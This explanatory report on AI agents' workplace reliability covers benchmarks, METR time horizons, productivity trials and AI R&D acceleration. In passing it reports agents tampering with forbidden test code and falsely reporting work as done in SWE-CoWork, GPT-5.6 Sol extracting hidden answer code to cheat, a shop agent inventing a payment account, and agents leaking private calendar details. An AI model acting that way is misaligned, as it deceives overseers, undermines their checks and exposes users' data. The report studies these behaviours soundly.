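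APEX-Agents, the third benchmark that Brand and Burnham reviewed, also suggests that task length isn't the main reason. Its 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law take experts only about two hours on average and mostly require a written answer. Yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%, far below the best on GDPval. The agents had to find the relevant documents among many irrelevant ones, and the developers had revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

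The most useful standard depends on what happens to the work next. If an expert will edit a draft anyway, a preference for the AI's version can show that it is a good starting point. If nobody will check the work before it goes to a customer, the client acceptance rate is much more relevant. None of these standards measures how long fixing a rejected result would take. The ring might only need its prongs redone, whereas GPT-6 Astra's experiment would have to be run again.

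### From completed projects to whole jobs

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained. The agent gets its instructions once, works alone and delivers one result, while employees discuss what the client wants, take account of company policy and change their plans after feedback. Brand and Burnham expect agents that score highly to change professional work as coding agents changed programming, with people spending less time producing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

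Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They excluded work that requires talking to a client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. An agent with a 100% automation rate could still be worse than people at such work. Agents had trouble with colleagues in CoworkerBench, which suggests that this omission matters.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Fable models, responds that AI is improving quickly. People can move to tasks AI can't yet do, but he expects AI to learn new tasks faster than people can find them. He therefore thinks organisations with very few human workers could take over parts of the economy. Recent results give his view some support. GPT-4o scored 12.4% on GDPval, and GPT-5.2 passed 70% little more than a year later. The best score on the Remote Labor Index nearly quadrupled between February and July 2026.

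If the odds of success on the Remote Labor Index kept growing as they did from October 2025 to July 2026, the best agent would complete half of the projects by about February 2027. But this estimate uses results from only two dates, and the agents had better tools and more time on the second. It also assumes that the remaining projects aren't much harder than the ones agents have already completed.

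Rapid improvement on self-contained projects also doesn't answer Brand and Burnham's objection, because agents could master every such project and still be bad at working out what a client wants. It would be a stronger response if agents improved at the rest of the job too. Mazeika and colleagues think this is possible because AI systems are developing general skills they could apply to new kinds of work, whereas a calculator automated only one task.

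Epoch AI's experience so far fits a gradual change. In an earlier trial, one of its researchers gave AI agents several of his own tasks. The agents failed all of them, though he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends repeating such trials regularly to see how much AI has improved. By October 2026, Epoch AI had partly handed over one charting step to AI models, but its staff still did the rest of the work themselves or checked and corrected the models' output.

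## How dependable are agents on everyday and office tasks?

An employer can stop checking an agent's work only if the agent reliably gets whole tasks right. The leading agents of late 2026 meet most of the requirements in office and everyday tasks, but missing one can make the result unusable. The share of tasks they get completely right depends on how many requirements each task has and whether the missed requirements are concentrated in a few tasks or spread across many.

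### Most of the tests but few of the assignments

The gap is widest in SWE-CoWork, the simulated software company described earlier. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests there but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. An assignment counts as complete only when the code passes every test for that assignment.

The assignments are large. KIberblick reports that the reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average. An agent starts with a note of about 200 words and has eight hours to gather the requirements from an average of six colleagues, write and test the code, and leave a handover note.

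An agent can pass 63% of tests but complete only 8% of assignments if it has to pass every test in an assignment, as in the earlier calculation for Epoch AI's rubric. If each assignment had five independent tests and the agent passed each one 63% of the time, it would complete about 10% of assignments (0.63⁵). With six tests, the figure would be about 6% (0.63⁶).

Real checks aren't independent. Several tests may rely on the same function, so one bug fails all of them. A misunderstood requirement can also fail several checks at once, and some assignments are easier than others on every check.

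The same number of failures can ruin many assignments or only a few, depending on how they are distributed. An agent given 100 assignments with ten checks each might fail 370 of the 1,000 checks. If all the failures were in 37 assignments, the other 63 would be complete, but if every assignment had three or four failures, none would be. A 63% pass rate is therefore compatible with any completion rate from 0% to 63%, and the SWE-CoWork result is near the bottom of that range.

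The simple calculation also fails as a forecast. In an experiment Xuan describes, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving received the complete requirements at the start. Both passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests, which brought GPT-6 Astra to nearly 79%. If each assignment had five or six independent checks, GPT-6 Astra's completion rate would have risen to between 24% and 31%, but it stayed at 8 of 101 assignments. The extra passes must have come mostly in assignments that still had some other fault.

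### How requirements get lost

In that experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 also had trouble getting information from colleagues even though it usually knew whom to ask. According to a detailed analysis described by KIberblick, it sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that it never returned to the question in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait.

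Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% failed even though the model already had the requirement. In 49 runs, it stopped with part of the assignment unfinished. Its handover notes were also unreliable, because almost a third of the requirements it reported as done failed their tests.

Agents also changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that explicitly forbade changes to existing tests. This is more serious than an unfinished feature, because the team uses those tests to check whether the software still works.

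The analysis covers only one model, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, classified its behaviour. GPT-5.6 Terra simulated the colleagues. A real colleague who had promised an answer might have sent it without a reminder, so fewer questions could be lost in a real company. The failed tests are stronger evidence because a program ran them.

Agents leave work incomplete even when they don't need to ask anyone questions. Each task in ExpertCrowd-SWE starts with a written request from a working engineer, with a median length of 148 words. The tasks are deliberately hard, and the best model earned about two-thirds of the available credit. Pigott reports that on 80 of the 100 tasks, none of the seven models earned full credit in all five of its runs.

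### Everyday tasks

The everyday tasks in ShellBench are much smaller, and agents complete far more of them. The median request is 43 words long, and the median workspace has 188 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. Most tasks have five to thirteen requirements, with a median of 7.5, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them.

In the November 2026 results, GPT-6 Astra came first with 62.5% of attempts passed, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%. If requirements were independent, a model would have to meet about 94% of them to pass 62.5% of tasks with 7.5 requirements each. The leading models may therefore be failing almost four in ten attempts despite meeting nearly all the requirements.

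These scores are averages over three levels of reasoning effort. In December, Koc and colleagues published results for 19 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Its score rose from 50.5% at the lowest effort to 66.4% at the highest, above GPT-6 Astra's 64.3%. But Gemini 4 Carbon scored 4.1 points lower at its highest effort than at its lowest.

Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that omitted information caused 51% of failures, and that the agent had already collected the information in 87% of those cases. About 44% of all failures therefore involved information the agent had found but didn't pass on.

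Some of these omissions are easy to fix. ShellBench has 87 requirements, across 77 tasks, that the answer name the files it is based on. The dinner task described earlier has one such requirement, and most attempts at the task failed only because they didn't meet it. The agents were at fault, since they were asked to name the files, but a user could get the names with one more question.

The scaffold can greatly affect how often such omissions occur. When GPT-6.1 Sol did the dinner task in a scaffold called Codex, eight of nine attempts failed only because they didn't name the sources. In another scaffold, OpenClaw, one of nine failed for that reason alone. The model was the same, so changing the software around it might prevent many of these failures. Koc and colleagues ran too few attempts on this one task to show how well that would work elsewhere.

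Other omissions could cause real trouble. In one task, the agent's plan had to allow for collecting a child from school, and in 646 of 846 attempts it did not. Nobody had to follow these plans, but a busy parent might not notice the omission.

An answer can also be correct and still do harm. In a task about booking a clinic appointment, a private calendar entry helps the agent choose a time, but the agent must not mention the entry in its reply. A user who checked only whether the time was suitable would miss such a disclosure. Of all the December attempts, 17.1% broke at least one safety requirement of this kind, as did 11.2% of the attempts that met every requirement for correctness.

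Grading errors both raise and lower the scores. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models tested, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When people checked a sample of its decisions on single requirements, they agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. A wrong fail affects scores more under this scoring rule because it fails the whole attempt, whereas a wrong pass changes the result only if the attempt met all the other requirements. For example, a judge that wrongly failed 2% of the requirements an agent had met would reject about 14% of perfect attempts (1 − 0.98⁷·⁵). The true success rates could be somewhat higher than the published ones.

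### Why the same tasks keep failing

ShellBench gave each model three attempts at every task in each setup. GPT-6 Astra completed 75.1% of tasks at least once and 48.8% all three times (Koc, 2026, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*). Rubio-Licht describes these figures as 75% accuracy that fell to 49% when the test was repeated. The second figure is lower because it counts only tasks the model completed on every attempt, not because the model got worse with repetition.

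If GPT-6 Astra had a 62.5% chance on every attempt at every task, it would complete about 95% of tasks at least once (1 − 0.375³) and about 24% all three times (0.625³). The real results are much further apart from task to task. The two published figures and the 62.5% average are enough to work out the whole distribution:

| Successful attempts out of three | GPT-6 Astra | If every attempt had a 62.5% chance |
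|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| Three | 48.8% | 24.4% |

The model got the same result in all three attempts on about 74% of tasks. After one failure, another attempt at the same task would fail about 77% of the time, roughly twice the average failure rate. After one success, another attempt would succeed about 86% of the time. Retrying a failed task therefore helps much less than the average score suggests, and finding out which tasks the agent can do helps much more.

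An office could do this by giving an agent each of its routine tasks several times and delegating only those it always completes. Three attempts per task would be too few, because an agent that succeeds at a task 86% of the time will complete it in all three attempts about 64% of the time. The office would also need to repeat the trial after changing the model or scaffold.

The table may slightly understate how consistent the model is. Koc notes that the judge graded each run only once, so some of the variation between attempts may come from the judge. A task can also fail every time because the model leaves out one required detail, such as a file name. Someone who didn't need that detail would count some of those failures as successes.

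GPT-6.2 Astra's results on CoworkerBench, described earlier, have the same pattern, so the split between easy and hard tasks isn't peculiar to ShellBench.

### A whole day without a mistake

ORGWorld applies the strict standard to longer work. It simulates 56 companies, each with a nine-hour workday, nine business systems, a staff handbook and 15 colleagues. The agent has to keep up with routine duties while running a project across departments, and some parts of the project can only be done by its colleagues. It also has to change its priorities as new events arrive during the day.

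Wong counts a day as solved only if the agent completes every required duty and does nothing forbidden. Programs check the results, including whether the agent acted in time. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%), while 13 of the 18 models solved 11 or fewer.

The eight-day difference between the top two models could be partly due to chance, but the gap between Fable 5.2 and the 13 weakest models is too large for chance to explain. An agent that completes fewer than one day in five needs constant supervision, while one that completes two in three might need only a careful check at the end of the day. The choice of model matters far more here than it does among the three ShellBench leaders, which were 1.1 points apart.

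Even 69.6% isn't enough for a manager who wants to leave the agent alone for long. If each day's result were independent of the others, an agent with that success rate would get through a five-day week without a failed day about 16% of the time (0.696⁵). It would need a daily success rate of about 98% to have a 90% chance of doing so. Some companies' days are probably much easier for the agent than others, just as some ShellBench tasks were, so it could do better than this at some businesses and much worse at others.

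Requiring perfection only from agents would be unfair. Employees also make mistakes and correct them the next morning, which a one-day test can't measure. An employer needs someone to find the mistake before it does harm, and an agent that reports unfinished work as done makes that less likely.

Simulated colleagues may also make the agent's workdays easier, partly because they are patient and partly because they coordinate in limited ways. CoworkerBench (Barres et al.) lets them coordinate only through the agent or a fixed script, whereas real colleagues can solve a problem among themselves or create one the agent doesn't know about.

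### Measuring dependability by the length of a task

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR first times people with relevant experience on a set of tasks, mainly in software. The tasks take people from a few seconds to many hours, and METR uses an average of the successful times as each task's length. It then has an AI model attempt each task several times and records how often the model succeeds.

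Models usually succeed more often on tasks that take people less time. METR fits a smooth S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here, p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which p is 80%.

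For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, so the model itself might take much more or less time. METR's estimates for the leading models of 2026 are much longer, and most of its tasks are now too easy for those models, but the relation between the 50% and 80% horizons is easiest to see with an older model.

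The two readings for GPT-5 imply that k is about 0.81. With that value, the curve gives a horizon of about 9 minutes at a 90% success rate and about half a minute at 99%. Someone who could accept only one failure in a hundred could therefore conclude that GPT-5 was suited only to tasks that take a person about thirty seconds or less.

### Why the 99% figure is fragile

That conclusion would be much too precise, because it depends on the shape of the curve far from the point where METR can measure it best. Another simple model assumes that an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of human work, so success halves with every 2 hours 17 minutes. It agrees with the logistic curve at 50% but not elsewhere:

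| Success rate | Logistic curve | Constant risk per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 44 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 21 min |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | 2 min |

The 80% horizon of 25 minutes can't show which model is right, because it comes from METR's logistic curve. Small changes to it also have a large effect on the 99% horizon, which would be about 14 seconds if the 80% horizon were 20 minutes and about a minute and a half if it were 35 minutes.

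Measuring the 99% horizon directly would be hard. An agent at that level fails only one attempt in a hundred, so testers would need hundreds of attempts on short tasks to estimate its failure rate. They would also need almost perfect tasks and grading, because if 2% of the tasks had a wrong answer key or an unclear instruction, even a flawless agent would score below 99%. By comparison, ShellBench's judge disagreed with people on about 10% of the sampled decisions.

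A 99% horizon would also be an average over different kinds of work. GPT-5 could be almost perfect at some ten-minute tasks and usually fail at some that take a person ten seconds, such as reading a clock. The half-minute figure is a useful warning that the horizon for high reliability is far shorter than the 50% horizon, but it doesn't mean that every shorter task is safe to delegate.

### Criticisms of the time horizon

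Many critics object to the 50% standard because few employers would accept work that fails half the time. METR replies that 50% is the point it can estimate most reliably, and it also publishes the 80% horizon. In its original study, the 80% horizon was about five times shorter but had grown at a similar rate. This is a good defence of the measure as a way to track progress, but neither horizon is enough for an employer who needs 99% reliability.

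Another criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents rarely have to deal with other people. METR rated its tasks for messiness and found that models did worse on the messier ones, but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. But even its messiest tasks are much tidier than a day in ORGWorld, so it is still an assumption that agents are improving at a similar rate on real office work.

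The human times are also uncertain, because they depend on who does the task. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of its own software to fix the same problems. It therefore advises readers to compare a horizon with the time a capable newcomer would need, not an expert who knows the project. A two-hour horizon could correspond to less than half an hour of work for a long-standing employee.

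The most basic objection is that a task's length may be a poor measure of its difficulty, as it was for the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. METR replies that length predicts success well on the tasks METR uses, and that it doesn't claim one horizon for all work. Its later comparison of several fields found far shorter horizons for operating a computer by sight than for software or mathematics. These replies are convincing for software, but they also mean that a horizon measured on programming can't be used to decide which office tasks to delegate.

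A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model's average success rate is 50%, so its chance of completing a particular task of that length may be higher or lower. A model could reach 50% by always completing half of the tasks and never completing the rest. GPT-6 Astra's ShellBench results are closer to that pattern than to an even chance on every task. An employer with a two-hour task would therefore learn more from running that task ten times than from knowing the model's horizon.

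## What happens when AI is used in real workplaces?

At work, people decide which tasks to give an AI system, check its output and deal with the consequences when it is wrong. A benchmark fixes the tasks in advance and measures only the output, so its results can lead us to overestimate or underestimate how useful the system will be in practice. A model that fails 40% of a benchmark's tasks could still save a lot of time if people learn which tasks to keep for themselves, while one that fails 10% might save none if people have to check everything to find the failures.

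Field studies measure AI's net effect on work. The most convincing ones assign access to AI at random, because people who choose to use it may already be faster or more motivated than those who don't. But such studies take months, so the models tested are often out of date by the time the results appear.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

The best-known randomised trial of AI at work found that AI slowed software developers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. Most tasks were an hour or two of work, in mature projects where the developers had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro,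 a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI than without it. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, so its size is much less certain than the developers' overconfidence. The researchers examined 21 factors that might explain it. Developers accepted less than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and reading and correcting code takes time even when they then discard it. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for an assistant to add. The result therefore applies to experts working on familiar code with early-2025 tools, and newcomers to the same projects might have saved time.

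### How the follow-up lost its comparison group

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, with more than 800 tasks between them. METR published the results in February 2026.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
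| Original 16, February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither shows a speed-up by itself. METR also considers the new estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

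An experiment could miss a large saving if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. The whole list would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the nine ordinary tasks, the experiment will show no effect.

METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, but notes that the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, finds a speed-up of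 about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. It deliberately uses assumptions that favour AI and doesn't present 20% as a best guess.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR nevertheless takes the new data as a sign that recent models speed developers up significantly. Anyone who cites the 19% slowdown to describe AI coding tools in late 2026 is therefore using a figure that METR itself no longer considers current.

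METR has since tried a design in which participants can't choose their tasks. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, gave participants eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had AI, the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. Models also tend to do best on tasks whose results are easy to measure, as a script's running time is.

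### Customer support and Danish pay records

Novices seem to gain more from AI than experts do. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found this in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support workers at a software company. The company gave different groups an assistant based on GPT-3 at different times, mostly in 2020 and 2021, so the economists could compare workers who had it with those still waiting.

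Workers who used the AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers worked faster and better. The most skilled and experienced workers got a little faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. This makes the slowdown in METR's trial less surprising, because the developers in it were also experts. Commenting on that trial, the economist Anders Humlum told Fortune that employers may not need to push AI on experienced people whose existing methods work well.

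Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for effects across a whole labour market in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect, such as accounting, teaching and journalism. They linked the answers to administrative records and compared how pay and hours changed for users and non-users, and at workplaces that did and didn't encourage chatbots. They found no significant effect on either in any occupation, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

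Workers reported that the chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, or roughly an hour of a 37-hour week. But contracts fix most people's hours and pay, and a worker who saves an hour may do a little more work or spend longer on another task. The records are far more accurate than people's memories, but they may not show a gain that neither the employer nor the worker turns into money.

Later American payroll data show a possible effect on hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, including software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same highly exposed jobs held steady or grew. The Danish study could easily miss such a change, because people a company never hires don't appear among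 its chatbot users. AI may not be the whole cause, since technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back. Both studies predate the agents of 2026.

### What surveys can establish

By late 2026, about a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in December. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms did. Gallup found that in the third quarter, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

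Gallup's higher figure is consistent with the Census Bureau's. The Census Bureau counts firms, most of which are small, and asks about recent use. Gallup counts employees, many of whom work for large firms, and its 53% includes people who have used a chatbot only a couple of times, and not recently. The share of employees who use AI daily, 16%, is probably a better guide to economic effects.

Using AI is more common than profiting from it. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that hadn't grown, while Stewart reported in October that near-daily AI use had more than doubled. The size of the effect could still have grown, because a company that gained 0.1% last year and 5% this year counts once in each year's survey. Managers also have to guess what their profit would have been without AI, which is difficult even with good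 accounts.

Workers face the same problem when they estimate their own gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much more value they created with AI and how much faster they worked. The two answers can differ a great deal. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but would never have spent two days on it without AI. Angels Den, a website for start-up investors, reports that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast but create only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. It also reports that about 2% of those emailed replied and that METR paid about 70% of participants.

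Surveys can therefore reliably show who uses AI and how often. But they are poor evidence of what it achieves, since METR's developers misjudged whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down even after doing the work themselves.

### Shops run by AI

In most workplaces, people catch an AI's mistakes before they do much harm. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with less of this checking. The agent chose stock, set prices, and dealt with suppliers and customers, while people did the physical work.

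In the first phase, in spring 2025, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them and told customers to pay into an account it had invented. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15, it didn't take the offer. Staff also talked it into discounts.

In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, gave the agent better tools, and had shops in three cities. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic credited much of this to procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before promising anything. A second agent acting as manager helped less. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

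Journalists at The Wall Street Journal ran a similar machine in their newsroom and soon persuaded it to give goods away, including a PlayStation 5, leaving it more than $1,000 in debt. Few real shops have customers so determined to make them lose money, but any shop that accepts messages from the public will attract some. The models are also several generations old. The shops are most useful as evidence that an agent can run the routine parts of a business and still be too easy to talk into a bad deal, a weakness that a test with honest, simulated customers would miss.

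### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The largest reported effects come from the companies that build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of its development work to AI, which is speeding up the rest. Most early evidence for this was weak. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed by the company in late 2025 claimed a 50% productivity boost. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that a later staff survey mostly captured impressions and didn't correspond to any clear definition of a speed-up.

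Counting code avoids relying on impressions, but it is hard to infer productivity from the count. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this would make researchers more than twice as productive if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In a study of OpenAI's Codex project, Epoch AI treats estimates of the time saved as an upper bound, because the engineers would have built less, or built it differently, without AI.

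METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a much more thorough attempt. METR's researchers worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to October, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they also reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

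Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

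That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

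The acceleration may have causes other than AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, as a cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and they now expect AI to outperform human researchers sooner than they previously forecast. Their forecast depends on a METR estimate that METR itself is unsure of.

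Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. In this case, though, the secrecy didn't hide an exaggeration, and Anthropic's public statement was if anything too modest. Brinsa reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI wasn't yet doubling the speed of its research, while one indicator in its private report implied a speedup of 1.97 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

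Press coverage was less careful. AP (2026) reported in its opening summary that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention there that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks. The limit matters because METR is unsure how far benchmark gains carry over to other work. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, an advanced Anthropic model it assessed in September, could fully automate AI research. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion about the leading models in October, after testing automated AI research.

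### From faster researchers to faster progress

In October, Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how this could be true even if models improve only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms requires researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, a simple economic model makes the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of their product:

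discovery rate ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, researchers would need to do four times as much work to make discoveries twice as fast, and nine times as much to make them three times as fast. Good ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten times for researchers.

This is close to the staff's own figure but doesn't confirm it, because the result depends heavily on the assumed weights. If labour accounted for two-thirds of discovery instead of half, the range would be about 2.8 to 5.2 instead of four to nine. The staff could also be overestimating their gains, as METR's developers did. The calculation is more convincing as an explanation of why a large speed-up for individuals produces a smaller one for the whole company, since ten experiments that take an afternoon to prepare may still have to wait for the same computers.

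### Why are the economic effects still small?

Weak capability is part of what limits profits from AI. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent of July 2026 produced acceptable work on about 16% of projects, so clients couldn't have automated most of them even if they wanted to. But McKinsey's 37% figure stayed flat while models improved greatly, which suggests that something else also limits profits.

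Checking costs explain why better models don't always pay off at once. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes, and instructing the AI and checking its work takes c minutes. If the result is usable with probability p, and the person otherwise starts again, the expected time with AI is:

c + (1 − p)T

AI saves time only when instructing it and checking its work take less time than its success rate multiplied by the time a person would need for the task. For a one-hour task, a 16% success rate leaves less than ten minutes for instructions and checking. The 62.5% that GPT-6 Astra reached on everyday tasks leaves about 37 minutes. A model can therefore improve for years without saving time on a task, and then become useful quite suddenly. Automated checks could reduce the time people spend checking, but METR's study of software patches showed that maintainers would reject many patches that pass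 such checks.

Slow adoption limits AI's effect on the whole economy. If the 16% of American employees who use AI daily each saved a tenth of their time, and nobody else saved any, the total saving would be only 1.6% of working time. Slow adoption can't explain the Danish result, though, because Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with non-users. The small savings per user and fixed pay explain that result better.

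Some gains may also be real but not yet visible. A company that retrains its staff and reorganises its work around AI pays for this immediately, but the benefits may take years to appear in its accounts. Such a delay is plausible for the agents of 2026, which few studies of pay or profit have covered so far. But it can't explain METR's original slowdown, because the trial compared the times developers recorded for each task, not a benefit that might appear later. The explanation is also easy to offer whenever expected gains are missing, and only later data can show whether it is right.

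Adoption is hardly a problem at Anthropic, yet METR estimates that AI makes the company about twice as fast at improving its models, while its staff feel 12 times faster. Anthropic has to wait for computing power, and most companies have similar waits, such as for a client's approval, a regulator's decision or a delivery. When these waits take up most of a project's time, even a very capable assistant will shorten the project only a little.

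## When do tests understate what AI can do?

A test can understate what an AI system can do because the system may fail for reasons other than a lack of skill. A good animation shows that an agent can make one, but an agent that fails to deliver one may have run out of time, had no video editor or received an unclear brief.

### Better elicitation on the Remote Labor Index

For its July 2026 results on freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, both coding agents that developers already use. It added a tool that let the models view a full desktop through screenshots, click or type, and check the result in a new screenshot. The models could then use graphical programs, such as Blender for 3D modeling and Audacity for sound, as well as the command line.

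The Center for AI Safety also allowed up to 24 hours per project. It added a second agent to criticise the first one's work, because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own output. The critic makes a larger budget more useful, since an agent that considers its first draft finished has no reason to spend more.

These changes probably raised the scores, but the published results don't show by how much. The best score rose 11.6 points, from 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, but Opus 4.6 has no score in the new setup. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, about 7.5 points below Fable 5, in nearly the same setup, although it had a budget of $50 per project and Fable 5 had $150. The other 4.1 points, between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, could come from the newer model, the better setup or both.

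Even this split is too simple, because a better setup may help a better model more. A model that can't operate Blender, for example, gains nothing from having it installed. Fable 5 might have done little better than Opus 4.6 in the old setup, in which case most of the rise required both the new model and the new tools. Running Opus 4.6 in the new setup and Fable 5 in the old one would show whether this is true.

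### Small budgets and faulty tasks

A budget that is too small can make a capable model look incapable. GPT-6 Astra set too small a budget in the pilot experiment it ran for Epoch AI, where 22% of the runs gave no answer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes some precautions. METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. It then runs the model six times on every task in a larger set and checks whether the model had enough budget.

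Faulty tasks also lower scores, for example when a benchmark's tests reject valid solutions, but cheating is harder to deal with. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting such a run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly, but counting it as a success may overstate it. METR's estimate for the model depended heavily on how it treated these runs.

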